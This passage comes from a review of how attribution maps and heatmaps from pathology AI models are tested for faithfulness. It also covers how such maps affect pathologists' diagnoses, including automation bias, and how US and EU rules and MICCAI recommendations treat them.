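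One advantage of this design over most tests on real tissue is that each patch's contribution to the label is known, because the label is a sum over patches. A tumour outline has only two values, whereas gene activity varies from patch to patch, and a map has to follow that variation to score well. The ranking of the methods also agrees with the patch-flipping results, where attention performed much worse than the other three.

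Even so, a map that only highlights tumour might do fairly well, because both genes are often more active in breast cancer cells than in the surrounding tissue. The researchers could test this by comparing the FASN map with ERBB2 activity and the ERBB2 map with FASN activity. If the swapped pairs correlated as strongly as the matched ones, the maps would be showing tumour rather than the activity of each gene. Another control would be to compare only tumour patches. The researchers also chose two genes for which they could train an accurate model, which favours a good result.

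The weak correlations for ERBB2 on one slide have at least two possible causes. The map may have misrepresented which tissue the model relied on, or the model may have predicted the gene's total activity from tissue that merely accompanies that activity. Patch flipping on the same model would help distinguish these causes, because it does not depend on where the gene is active.

A developer could run the same test on a graph model, but would need to compute the map at the raw patch features. A map computed after message passing would be blurred compared with the measurements, so its correlation with them would probably be lower.

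### Different routes to the same prediction

The researchers also studied a model that predicts HPV infection in head and neck cancer. It was again a transformer without a graph, and it had an AUC of 0.90. Pathologists know some signs of infection, such as small tumour cells with dark nuclei and many immune cells within the tumour, but laboratories confirm the infection with a protein stain or a molecular test. No outline of the "correct" tissue exists for comparison.

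Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest relevance scores on each HPV-positive slide. Software then identified the cells in those patches and recorded whether they lay inside the tumour, at its border or outside it. Grouping the slides by these counts gave four groups and one outlier:

- In one group, immune cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells in the highlighted patches. A pathologist confirmed dense infiltration, a known sign of HPV.
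- In another, many of the highlighted cells were immune cells outside the tumour. Every slide in this group came from the tonsil.
- In a third, 74% of the highlighted cells were tumour cells and few were immune cells. On five of these slides, the pathologist found no typical sign of HPV and saw features more typical of uninfected tumours.
- The last group had no pronounced pattern.

The tonsil group suggests that the model uses a shortcut. HPV-positive tumours often arise in the tonsil, so a model can improve its predictions by recognising the organ instead of the infection. A pathologist might dismiss the highlighted tissue outside the tumour as an error in the map, but the map could be accurately showing that the model uses this shortcut. The third group might contain a sign of infection that pathologists don't yet know, or it might reflect another shortcut.

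These interpretations need a further control, because the cell counts describe the highlighted patches without comparing them with the rest of the slide. The tonsil normally contains many immune cells, so a random 10% of patches from a tonsil slide would also include many immune cells outside the tumour. If random patches produced the same four groups, the groups would reflect differences between the slides rather than between the model's strategies. Copying patches between slides, as Luo and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. The researchers could add normal tonsil tissue to HPV-negative slides from other sites and check whether the prediction changes.

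## What pathologists make of the maps, and how the maps change their diagnoses

Researchers can evaluate a map by asking pathologists what they think of it, or by measuring how their diagnoses change when they use the software. Opinions are easier to collect, and many papers report only those. Changes in diagnosis are more relevant to patients, but in the main studies so far, pathologists saw the map together with the model's answer, so the map's effect can't be separated from the answer's.

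### Looking over maps and patches

Usually, one or two pathologists look at some maps and judge whether the red areas make sense. In *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a graph-free CLAM model that predicts survival in liver cancer. Two pathologists who knew neither the patients' outcomes nor the model's predictions checked whether areas of high attention matched relevant features, such as dense tumour, dead tissue (necrosis) and invasion of the connective tissue. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave no scores.

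Almost any map would pass this review, because much of a liver cancer slide shows at least one of those features. In the paper's examples, high-attention patches from a patient who died show immune cells and a reaction in the connective tissue, while those from a survivor show a dividing cell and necrosis. Pathologists usually associate cell division and necrosis with aggressive cancer, so the opposite pattern would be less surprising. The model may have treated this tissue as evidence against its prediction, since attention doesn't show whether a patch counted for or against it, or the model may have learned something odd. Reviewers can't notice the mismatch unless they know the prediction.

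Zheng, Jian and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis Status from Primary Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Histology Slides*, ran a stricter review. Their model pools patches by attention, without a graph, to predict whether bladder cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. They took the 15 top-scoring patches from each of 100 slides, 50 of which came from patients whose cancer had spread. One pathologist classified all 1,500 patches without knowing which patients' cancer had spread.

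| Tissue in the patch | Cancer had spread (750 patches) | Cancer had not spread (750 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 45 | 654 |
| Connective tissue with inflammation | 241 | 0 |
| Connective tissue without inflammation | 95 | 16 |
| Other, including immune cells | 369 | 80 |

The pathologist had to give an answer for every patch, so these counts are more informative than a general impression. They show convincingly that the top patches differ between the two groups of patients. The statistical test treats the 750 patches in each group as independent, although they come from only 50 slides. That cannot explain a difference as large as 6% against 87% for tumour.

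The counts do not show why the patches differ. Slides from patients whose cancer had spread may contain more inflamed connective tissue overall, in which case randomly chosen patches would differ too. Including 15 random patches from each slide in the review would have tested this. The review also had only one reader, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. It can't establish that the model relied on the inflammation, because testing that would require removing the inflamed tissue and rerunning the model.

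This kind of review would be harder to interpret for a graph model. After message passing, a patch of connective tissue may score highly because it lies next to a tumour. A pathologist who sees only the patch would count it as connective tissue, without seeing the tumour that raised its score.

### Ratings for a graph model

Dad and colleagues built HiGATE, a graph model of cells and tissue regions, and asked five board-certified pathologists to rate its explanations from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The explanations covered 150 tissue patches, 50 from each of three datasets.

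| Explanation | Diagnostic relevance | Links cells to tissue | Clinical trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiGATE | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| HACT-Net, an earlier cell-and-tissue graph model | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

HiGATE's lead is large, but the comparison favours it in some ways. Its explanations combine cells and tissue regions by design, whereas Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer usually work at one scale, so they were likely to do badly on the second question. The description of the study also doesn't mention hiding the methods' names from the raters. If the pathologists knew which explanations came from the new method, they could have scored those higher.

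The ratings don't measure accuracy or faithfulness. The pathologists found Grad-CAM's explanations more relevant than GNNExplainer's, although GNNExplainer did slightly better in the paper's removal test. That difference is small, so the result only weakly suggests that pathologists may prefer the less faithful of two maps.

Trust is useful only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Dad and colleagues report a single average for all patches, so an average trust rating of 4.0 could include high ratings for explanations of wrong predictions. Testing on single patches also leaves out much of a pathologist's work. On a whole slide, the map should help the pathologist decide where to look among thousands of patches, and a rating of one small image can't measure whether it does.

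### How pathologists use explanations at work

*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) is a quantitative and qualitative study of how people interact with samples of explanation techniques for digital pathology. It describes dilemmas that developers of medical explanations face and proposes principles for safer designs. The pathologists interviewed for the study clearly preferred visual explanations. This is a reason for developers to offer maps, but it is not evidence that pathologists read them correctly.

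In *xPath*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021) observed pathologists using a tool that grades meningioma, a common brain tumour. Its networks, which are not graph-based, detect dividing cells, necrosis and other grading criteria. The screen shows a suggested grade and lists the evidence for each criterion. Each suspected dividing cell comes with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map marking the pixels that contributed to the detection.

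Twelve pathology professionals, eight of them residents, graded small test cases with xPath and with an ordinary slide viewer. They were right in 17 of 20 cases with xPath and 7 of 12 with the viewer. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues attribute all three errors made with xPath to over-reliance on it. The participants spent most of their effort checking the evidence on the screen, missed features that the software had also failed to detect, and chose too low a grade. One said they "got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to examine the entire case. Even a perfectly faithful attribution map carries the same risk. If the model fails to detect a small tumour, the map will show it in blue, and a pathologist who follows the red areas may never look there.

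Two participants found the saliency maps hard to interpret, especially when the colour was scattered across the image. Another used the maps to work out that the software had probably mistaken neutrophils, a type of immune cell, for dividing cells. This is a good use of a map because the pathologist could check the highlighted cell directly.

All twelve participants preferred xPath to the viewer, and they rated their confidence in their accuracy with it at 6 out of 7. They reported less effort with xPath but took longer, at 7 minutes 13 seconds per case compared with 5 minutes 56 seconds. None of these ratings would have revealed the over-reliance. The study can't separate the effect of the saliency maps from that of the suggested grade and the list of evidence, because xPath showed them all together.

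### Liver cancer: when the model is right and when it is wrong

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) measured diagnoses in a larger experiment. Eleven pathologists read the same 80 slides to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. Each pathologist read every slide once with the assistant's help and once without, at least two weeks apart, and half of them began with help.

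To get help, the pathologist selected and uploaded a piece of tumour. An image network that did not use a graph returned a probability for each cancer, along with class activation maps, which highlight the regions most consistent with each diagnosis. The maps covered only the uploaded piece, so they could not show the pathologist overlooked tissue elsewhere on the slide.

Overall, the pathologists made 790 correct diagnoses out of 880 (89.8%) without help and 804 (91.4%) with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The improvement became significant (p = 0.045) when Kiani and colleagues left out two pathologists who did not fit the study's experience groups, but those two had done worse with help.

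The average effect is small because two large effects in opposite directions largely cancel out. The table gives the pathologists' accuracy by tumour grade. Grade 3 tumours look least like normal tissue and are the hardest to classify.

| Tumour | No help, all slides | Help, model right | Help, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

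These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the slides the model got wrong may also have been harder for the pathologists. A fairer comparison uses the same slides with and without the model's help. In that comparison, help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the model was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. For a pathologist with an 80% chance of being right without help (odds of 4 to 1), that chance would rise to about 94% when the model was right and fall to about 50% when it was wrong.

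Wrong advice made diagnoses worse among specialists in digestive diseases as well as trainees. The maps evidently did not give the pathologists enough reason to reject it. The maps may have made the wrong answer more convincing, or they may have prevented some errors that the probability alone would have caused. The experiment can't show which, because the pathologists never saw the probability without the maps.

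The model was right on only 84% of slides, below the pathologists' own average. A more accurate model would give wrong advice less often, so the overall result would probably look better. But nothing in the study suggests that pathologists would reject the wrong advice it still gave.

### Kidney cancer: a gain that copying could explain

*A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion for Accurate Grading* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used attention heatmaps, which many slide models produce. A junior pathologist in training and a senior expert graded 445 slides from patients with kidney cancer, including slides of normal tissue. They graded each slide five times without help, then five more times with the heatmap and predicted grade from CLAM, a model that has no graph.

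The model's help raised the junior pathologist's accuracy from 73.7% to 78.7% and the expert's from 82.4% to 85.6%. The model alone had an average accuracy of 77.1%, so the junior pathologist could have obtained about two thirds of the improvement by copying the predicted grade and ignoring the map. Copying would have lowered the expert's accuracy, so the expert must have followed the model selectively or improved for another reason.

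One such reason is practice, since both pathologists always worked without help first and had graded every slide five times before they saw a heatmap. Kiani and colleagues avoided this problem by having half of their pathologists begin with help. The kidney study also doesn't report results separately for slides the model got right and slides it got wrong, so readers can't tell whether the averages include the kind of harm seen in the liver study.

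Even with the model's help, the junior pathologist was less accurate than the expert working without it, though the paper suggests that the model could help junior pathologists reach expert-level performance.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is accepting a computer's advice without checking it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from software that was not graph-based. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

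The predictions reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know whether a sample passes a threshold, because a DNA test may not work with too few tumour cells. Using a threshold of 25%, Rosbach and colleagues found 67 cases in which a participant switched to the software's answer. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

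An estimate can become more accurate and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the true value is 27% and a pathologist estimates 40%, the error is 13 points, but the sample correctly passes. If the software then estimates 20% and the pathologist changes the estimate to 22%, the error falls to 5 points, but the sample wrongly fails. A study that reported only the average error would not show this harm.

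The 38 overturned answers are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with help. The rate would be higher among only the cases where this error was possible, those in which the participant was right at first and the software was wrong. But such estimates vary, and the participants never repeated the task without help, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

The countdown did not make these errors more frequent, with 19 in each half. Their average size rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, but this comparison rests on few cases that varied widely. The evidence for greater reliance under time pressure is better. For each estimate, the researchers calculated

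$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

where $I$ is the participant's initial estimate, $A$ is the software's prediction and $F$ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing a prediction of 60% has a reliance of 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. The measure ignores direction, however. Someone who moves from 40% to 30%, away from the same prediction, still has a reliance of 0.25.

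Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, therefore analysed the same experiment with a regression that predicts each participant's final estimate from their initial estimate and the software's prediction. The software's prediction had nearly as much influence as the initial estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. They interpret this as anchoring, or giving too much weight to a number one has seen. However, they note that giving independent advice about half the weight is usually reasonable, so the result shows that the software influenced the participants, but not that they gave it too much weight.

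Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the software less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A pathologist's confidence in a diagnosis made with the software is therefore poor evidence that they checked its advice.

### Advice that matches the pathologist's own error

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. They selected cases in which the participant's initial and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points. When the prediction was within 15 points of the initial estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the initial estimate. When the prediction was further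 away, its weight was 0.43 and that of the initial estimate was 0.47.

This fits the idea that people accept advice more readily when it repeats their own mistake. But the selection of cases may have contributed to the difference. Only the first group also required the final estimate to be wrong in the same direction as the prediction, which favours cases where the participant stayed close to it. A regression also has trouble separating the effects of two numbers that are close together. The conclusion is plausible, but the exact weights are unreliable.

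Confirmation bias would be a particular concern for attribution maps. If a pathologist mistakes inflamed tissue for tumour, a map that highlights that tissue would reassure them, even if the model has made the same mistake. Their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right, because the same appearance can mislead both.

The experiment also tested people who had a fairly direct explanation of the software's prediction. Along with the predicted percentage, the screen showed one tumour cell and one other cell, the examples the software was most confident about. Participants could also switch on dots that marked every cell the software had found, red for tumour and teal for the rest. The software calculated its percentage from these detections, so the dots showed where the number came from, which an attribution map can only estimate. Anyone who suspected an error could have looked for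 cells marked in the wrong colour.

Wrong advice still overturned correct answers, so making a faithful explanation available does not guarantee that people will use it to catch errors. Such an overlay may still be useful, since the dots were optional and ten seconds left little time to inspect them. The two example cells may have made the advice more persuasive, because a program's most confident detections are likely to look right even when its total is wrong. The experiment can't test this, since every participant who received help saw the percentage and the examples together.

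### Reducing over-reliance

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) review studies from other fields and note that many did not find that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice, although many researchers had hoped they would. One likely reason is that explanations take effort to understand, and a busy doctor may skip them.

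They tested a different remedy, in which several pathologists use the software separately and the majority decides. In their experiment, 32 medical professionals marked dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours, first without and later with AI suggestions. The researchers then took majority votes among randomly chosen participants. Moving from one assisted reader to a vote of three raised the share of marked cells that were truly dividing from 82% to 90%, and the share of dividing cells found from 82% to 84%. The measure of how well people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice improved by about 31%, and the measure of how well they accepted correct advice by about 9%.

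Voting works best when readers make different mistakes. If the same convincing map misleads all three pathologists, the vote will repeat their error. Voting also takes three times as much of the pathologists' time, so laboratories might reserve it for difficult cases. The experiment tested voting rather than maps and did not use a graph model, but voting does not depend on how the software reaches its answer.

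### Separating the map from the answer

None of the studies described here compared pathologists who saw only the model's answer with pathologists who also saw the map, so they can't show what the map itself contributes. The liver, kidney and brain tumour studies compared working without help to working with both the answer and the map, and the tumour-percentage experiment did the same with a different kind of overlay. These studies did not use graph models. The HiGATE study did, but it collected ratings rather than diagnoses.

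Such a trial would also need to report results separately for slides the model gets right and slides it gets wrong. Suppose the model is right on 85 of 100 slides. Shown only the model's answer, pathologists diagnose 80 of those 85 correctly, and 6 of the other 15. With the map added, they diagnose 83 and 3 correctly. The map has halved the number of model errors they catch, but the total doesn't show this because it is 86 in both cases. A safer map would make the model's wrong answers easier to reject.

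A third group could see the answer with a misleading map, such as one from a model with random weights after the patch encoder. If this map changed diagnoses as much as the real one, the effect would come from a plausible picture on the screen, not from information about the model. Researchers should run this comparison on archived slides, where a wrong diagnosis can't affect a patient.

Wrong predictions from graph models should also influence pathologists, because a predicted diagnosis looks the same on the screen whichever model produced it. The map's effect is less certain. Message passing can colour healthy tissue around a tumour, and GraphCAM can give a whole cluster of patches the same strong colour. A pathologist might dismiss a correct prediction because the colour extends past the tumour's edge, or accept a wrong one because the map looks smooth and anatomical. A trial with a graph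 model could test both possibilities by showing some pathologists a map computed after message passing and others a map of the same prediction traced back to the raw patches.

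## Maps in laboratory software and the guidance on using them

In routine work, a pathologist would see a map as a coloured layer over the slide in the laboratory's viewer, next to a predicted class and a score. The colours can represent different quantities depending on the model. The US rule for such software requires makers to test whether the coloured area contains the right tissue, but not whether the model used that tissue.

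### From the scanner to the screen

*Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* (Angeloni, Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system at Gravina Hospital in Caltagirone, Italy. It connects 16 trained models to the laboratory information system, the software in which pathologists track samples and open slides. Ten of the models classify single patches, and six make one prediction for the whole slide. The paper describes none of them as a graph model.

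When a scanner finishes a slide, the laboratory system looks up the tissue type and stain in a table to choose a model. It then sends a server the model's name and the location of the image. The server runs the model, writes the result into a project for the free slide viewer QuPath, and returns the prediction. The pathologist opens the slide from the usual list and switches on the overlay. Pathologists can also request a model by hand, which is the only way to run the ones that predict mutations or survival.

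The median request took 2.47 minutes, but running the model and building the map took a median of 18 seconds. Much of the difference was probably time spent waiting in the queue.

If staff register a sample under the wrong tissue type, the software runs the wrong model. Angeloni and colleagues call this extremely rare, and a pathologist can rerun the slide with the right model. But the wrong model would still colour the slide, so the error may not be visible in the map.

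### What the colours stand for

The system draws three kinds of overlay. For a patch classifier with two classes, it colours each patch by its score for one of them, typically the more serious, such as tumour. For a patch classifier with more than two classes, it colours each patch by its highest-scoring class, so a patch that scores 0.35 for tumour, 0.33 for connective tissue and 0.32 for necrosis gets the same colour as one that scores 0.99 for tumour. Both maps show the model's own predictions for each patch, so there is no separate slide prediction that they could misrepresent.

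Attention models get a density map. The software converts each patch's attention to a percentile and places one to nine points at the patch's centre. A patch at or above the 90th percentile gets nine points, and a patch below the 20th gets one. QuPath then colours the slide by the density of points, using a tool designed to find hotspots, such as clusters of dividing cells.

Like CLAM's heatmaps, a density map keeps only the order of the attention weights. A patch's colour can also depend on how much tissue surrounds it. If QuPath counts the points in a patch and its adjacent patches, and every patch has five points, a patch in the middle of the tissue has a count of 45 and one on a straight edge has 30. The edge patch looks less important, although both patches have the same attention. Needle biopsies are narrow, so much of their tissue lies near an edge.

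The paper shows a slide that the software labelled as having a mutation in the cancer gene BRAF (score 0.58) and a DNA repair defect (score 0.93). Density maps for the two predictions could look equally vivid, so the pathologist would have to read the scores to see that the BRAF prediction was barely better than chance.

From April 2024 to January 2025, the system processed 11,805 slides from 3,157 patients. Nobody used the results for clinical decisions, and the team did not validate the models clinically. Four of the department's five pathologists rated the QuPath display intuitive or very intuitive in a survey. The survey collected their impressions and did not test whether they understood what a density map measures.

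The system can accept any trained model, so a laboratory could add a graph-based one. If the software drew the model's attention as a density map, message passing inside the model would blur the result, and counting points across neighbouring patches would then blur it further.

### What authorised products display

Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab*, a consultancy's review, covers four US authorisations from 2021 to 2025. One is for cervical cell samples and three are for prostate biopsies. The prostate products give their users very different output:

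| Product | US decision | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | A single point on a suspicious slide |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | A flag, a score and a heatmap |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Risk categories and ten-year risk estimates |

Paige Prostate runs after the pathologist has first reviewed the slide. According to the US government's device record, AccessGUDID's *Paige Prostate*, it gives the coordinates of the one location most likely to contain cancer. This point can direct the pathologist to a missed tumour, but it can't show the tumour's extent or mark a second one. The product may display more elsewhere. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from the British health assessment body NICE, describes software that marks, grades and measures suspicious areas.

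Galen Second Read checks biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. According to the US device regulator's clearance summary (FDA, 2025), the software shows a score and heatmap only for slides it flags as likely to contain cancer. The pathologist can fade the heatmap or turn it off, then accept the flag, reject it or order more tests. Slides without a flag get no map, so the pathologist can't see why the software missed a tumour.

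ArteraAI Prostate predicts whether a known cancer will spread and whether the patient will die from it. The FDA decision summary describes a report that a pathologist approves and releases to the treating doctor.

Galen is a convolutional network, a standard type of image model. The official descriptions of the other two refer to a neural network or deep learning, but not to a graph. None of the three is known to be a graph model, so their clearance is not evidence about maps from graph models.

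The makers of the two detection products also had to show how pathologists performed with them. In a study FDA reports for Paige Prostate, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software's help. Cancer detection improved by 7.3% on average with the software, but the study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

In Galen's study, 12 pathologists working without help missed cancer in 113 of 1,187 readings of cancer slides. With the software's help, they corrected 41 of these misses but raised 36 more false alarms in 1,127 readings of benign slides. The summary does not separate the other 72 misses into those the software failed to flag and those it flagged but the pathologist rejected. The second number would help show whether pathologists accept the heatmap when it is right.

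### What US and EU rules require

Paige Prostate and Galen fall under a US rule published in February 2023. The online federal code (eCFR) gives its text in *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, and eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* shows the same text on 12 August 2026. The rule lists image overlays and heatmaps as examples of output that makers must assess. Makers must show that the software detects and locates the relevant regions on an independent set of slides, within an error threshold set in advance. They must also measure how results vary between operators, scanners and sites, and compare pathologists' accuracy with and without the software.

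The rule provides for human oversight mainly through the label, which must present the software as an aid, instruct users to also perform a complete standard evaluation of the slide, and describe situations in which the software may fail.

Galen's maker met the localisation requirement by comparing its heatmaps with regions that pathologists had marked. The FDA summary describes the two as consistent but gives no overlap score. CAP Today's trade report *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025), which uses the product's other name, gives a positive predictive value of 99.6% for the heatmap. Highlighted areas were therefore almost always cancer, but this figure does not measure how much cancer the heatmap failed to highlight. The FDA summary reports how results held up across repeated scans and different scanners for whole-slide calls, but not for the heatmap. For cancer slides, 97.4% of calls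 were correct on repeated scans with one scanner and 96.6% across three scanners. For benign slides, the figures were 88.6% and 86.0%.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Innani and colleagues say these include disclosing the training data, the intended use and the performance in patient subgroups. They also say the Act requires contestability, meaning that people can inspect, challenge and override the output. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires oversight by people who can disregard it and are aware of automation bias. The Act takes effect in stages, so some duties may not yet apply to products already on sale.

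Neither the US rule nor these two articles require a map to be faithful to the model. A separate program that detects tumour could pass the US localisation test with an accurate heatmap, even if the model that made the slide prediction relied on the scanner's trace. Innani and colleagues write that neither the FDA's framework nor the one for the CE mark, which medical products need for sale in the EU, specifies how much evidence about explanations is enough.

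Whether this is a problem depends on what the maker says the map shows. Galen's label describes the heatmap as marking tissue "likely to contain cancer". This is a claim about the slide, and comparing the heatmap with pathologists' outlines is the right way to test it. If the maker presented the same heatmap as an explanation of the software's score, the maker would also need removal tests or other evidence of faithfulness.

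Some experts do not think explanations should be mandatory. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that the European Society for Medical Oncology convened on software that predicts biomarkers. The panel classed performance and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. It reasoned that a reproducible tool that has succeeded in clinical trials can be worth adopting even if nobody can explain each prediction. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, that the need for explanation grows with the risk of the decision.

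### What the MICCAI group recommends

Innani and colleagues wrote their recommendations, published in August 2026, for the computational pathology group of MICCAI, a research society for medical image computing. They ask developers to move from showing heatmaps to verifying them, and they list different checks for each type of map:

| Map | Settings to report | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | None specific | Agreement with pathologists' outlines and measured tissue features; effect of disturbing the attention; stability across scanners, stains and hospitals |
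| Grad-CAM | The layer used | Change when the model's weights or labels are randomised; effect of removing or adding highlighted regions; stability across sites |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and number of steps | Effect of removing or adding highlighted regions; stability across stains and scanners |
| Relevance propagation | The propagation rules and their settings | Comparison with Grad-CAM and removal tests; consistency across patient groups and scanners |

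The group also recommends publishing at least one gradient-based map and one made by altering the input, and describing where they disagree. Agreement between the two would strengthen the evidence, though less so for some graph models, because two maps computed after message passing could share the same misleading halo around a tumour.

Innani and colleagues suggest measuring stability by correlating maps across scanners and institutions. This is straightforward if a laboratory scans the same glass slide twice and aligns the images. Slides from two hospitals contain different tissue, so developers would have to compare a summary instead, such as the share of attribution that falls on tumour.

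A map can be faithful without being stable. The hypothetical classifier that uses the scanner's trace to identify cancer would probably change its prediction if the slide were scanned on the other hospital's scanner, and a faithful map should change too. Developers therefore need to report changes in the prediction alongside changes in the map.

The group would require stronger evidence for riskier uses. A picture of the highlighted regions might be enough for low-risk uses such as sorting slides before review. Moderate-risk uses would need numerical tests of faithfulness, and high-risk uses would need several methods and tests across sites.

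Because the more faithful methods can be slow, Innani and colleagues suggest using them during validation and then showing only fast maps, such as attention or Grad-CAM, in daily use. This could undermine these tests, because good results for relevance propagation are little evidence about an attention map of the same slide. The two performed very differently in the large patch-removal benchmark. The developer should test the map that pathologists will see. Speed is also less of an obstacle for patch-level maps, which don't have to be traced back to billions of pixels.

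The recommendations include no checks specific to graphs, such as reporting how the software draws edges or whether it computes the map before or after message passing.

### A prostate tool tested without its users

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* about what their evidence lacks. Their software detects and grades cancer in prostate biopsies. It uses a convolutional network, not a graph, to outline regions of tissue and colour them by type. Benign tissue is green, and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, from least to most aggressive, are yellow, light blue and deep blue.

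These overlays are more closely connected to the prediction than most attribution maps are. A second program classifies the slide as benign or malignant using the type, size and confidence of the outlined regions. The overlay therefore shows part of this program's input, but not how much each region contributed to the classification.

On 150 slides, the software found all 109 cancers and correctly cleared 38 of the 41 benign slides. By majority opinion, 11 pathologists working without it found 107 cancers and cleared 39 benign slides. The software graded cancers less accurately than it detected them, matching the expert grade on 57 of the cancer slides, grading 47 too high and 5 too low. On two slides it assigned the highest grade group instead of the second lowest because it misclassified damaged or badly prepared tissue as pattern 5.

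A pathologist who looked beneath the deep blue colour might recognise such an artefact at once, or might accept the higher grade. No pathologist used the software in the study, so it can't show which would happen. Saraf and colleagues state that without a group of assisted readers they can't claim that the software improves accuracy, confidence or reporting time. The slides also came from a single type of scanner, so the study didn't test whether the overlays are stable across scanners.

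Until such evidence exists, they propose that pathologists record their own diagnosis before seeing the output, and that the viewer always let them turn off the overlay. They also suggest showing the grade after the tumour's location, to reduce anchoring. Laboratories would record every diagnosis that a pathologist changed after seeing the output, along with the reason for accepting or rejecting the output.

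They propose a future trial comparing pathologists who work alone, those who get help finding tumour but no suggested grade, and those who get both the coloured regions and the grade. The trial would also count how many of the changes prompted by the software were wrong. This design could show whether the suggested grade does harm, but not what the overlay adds to the grade, because no group would see the grade alone.
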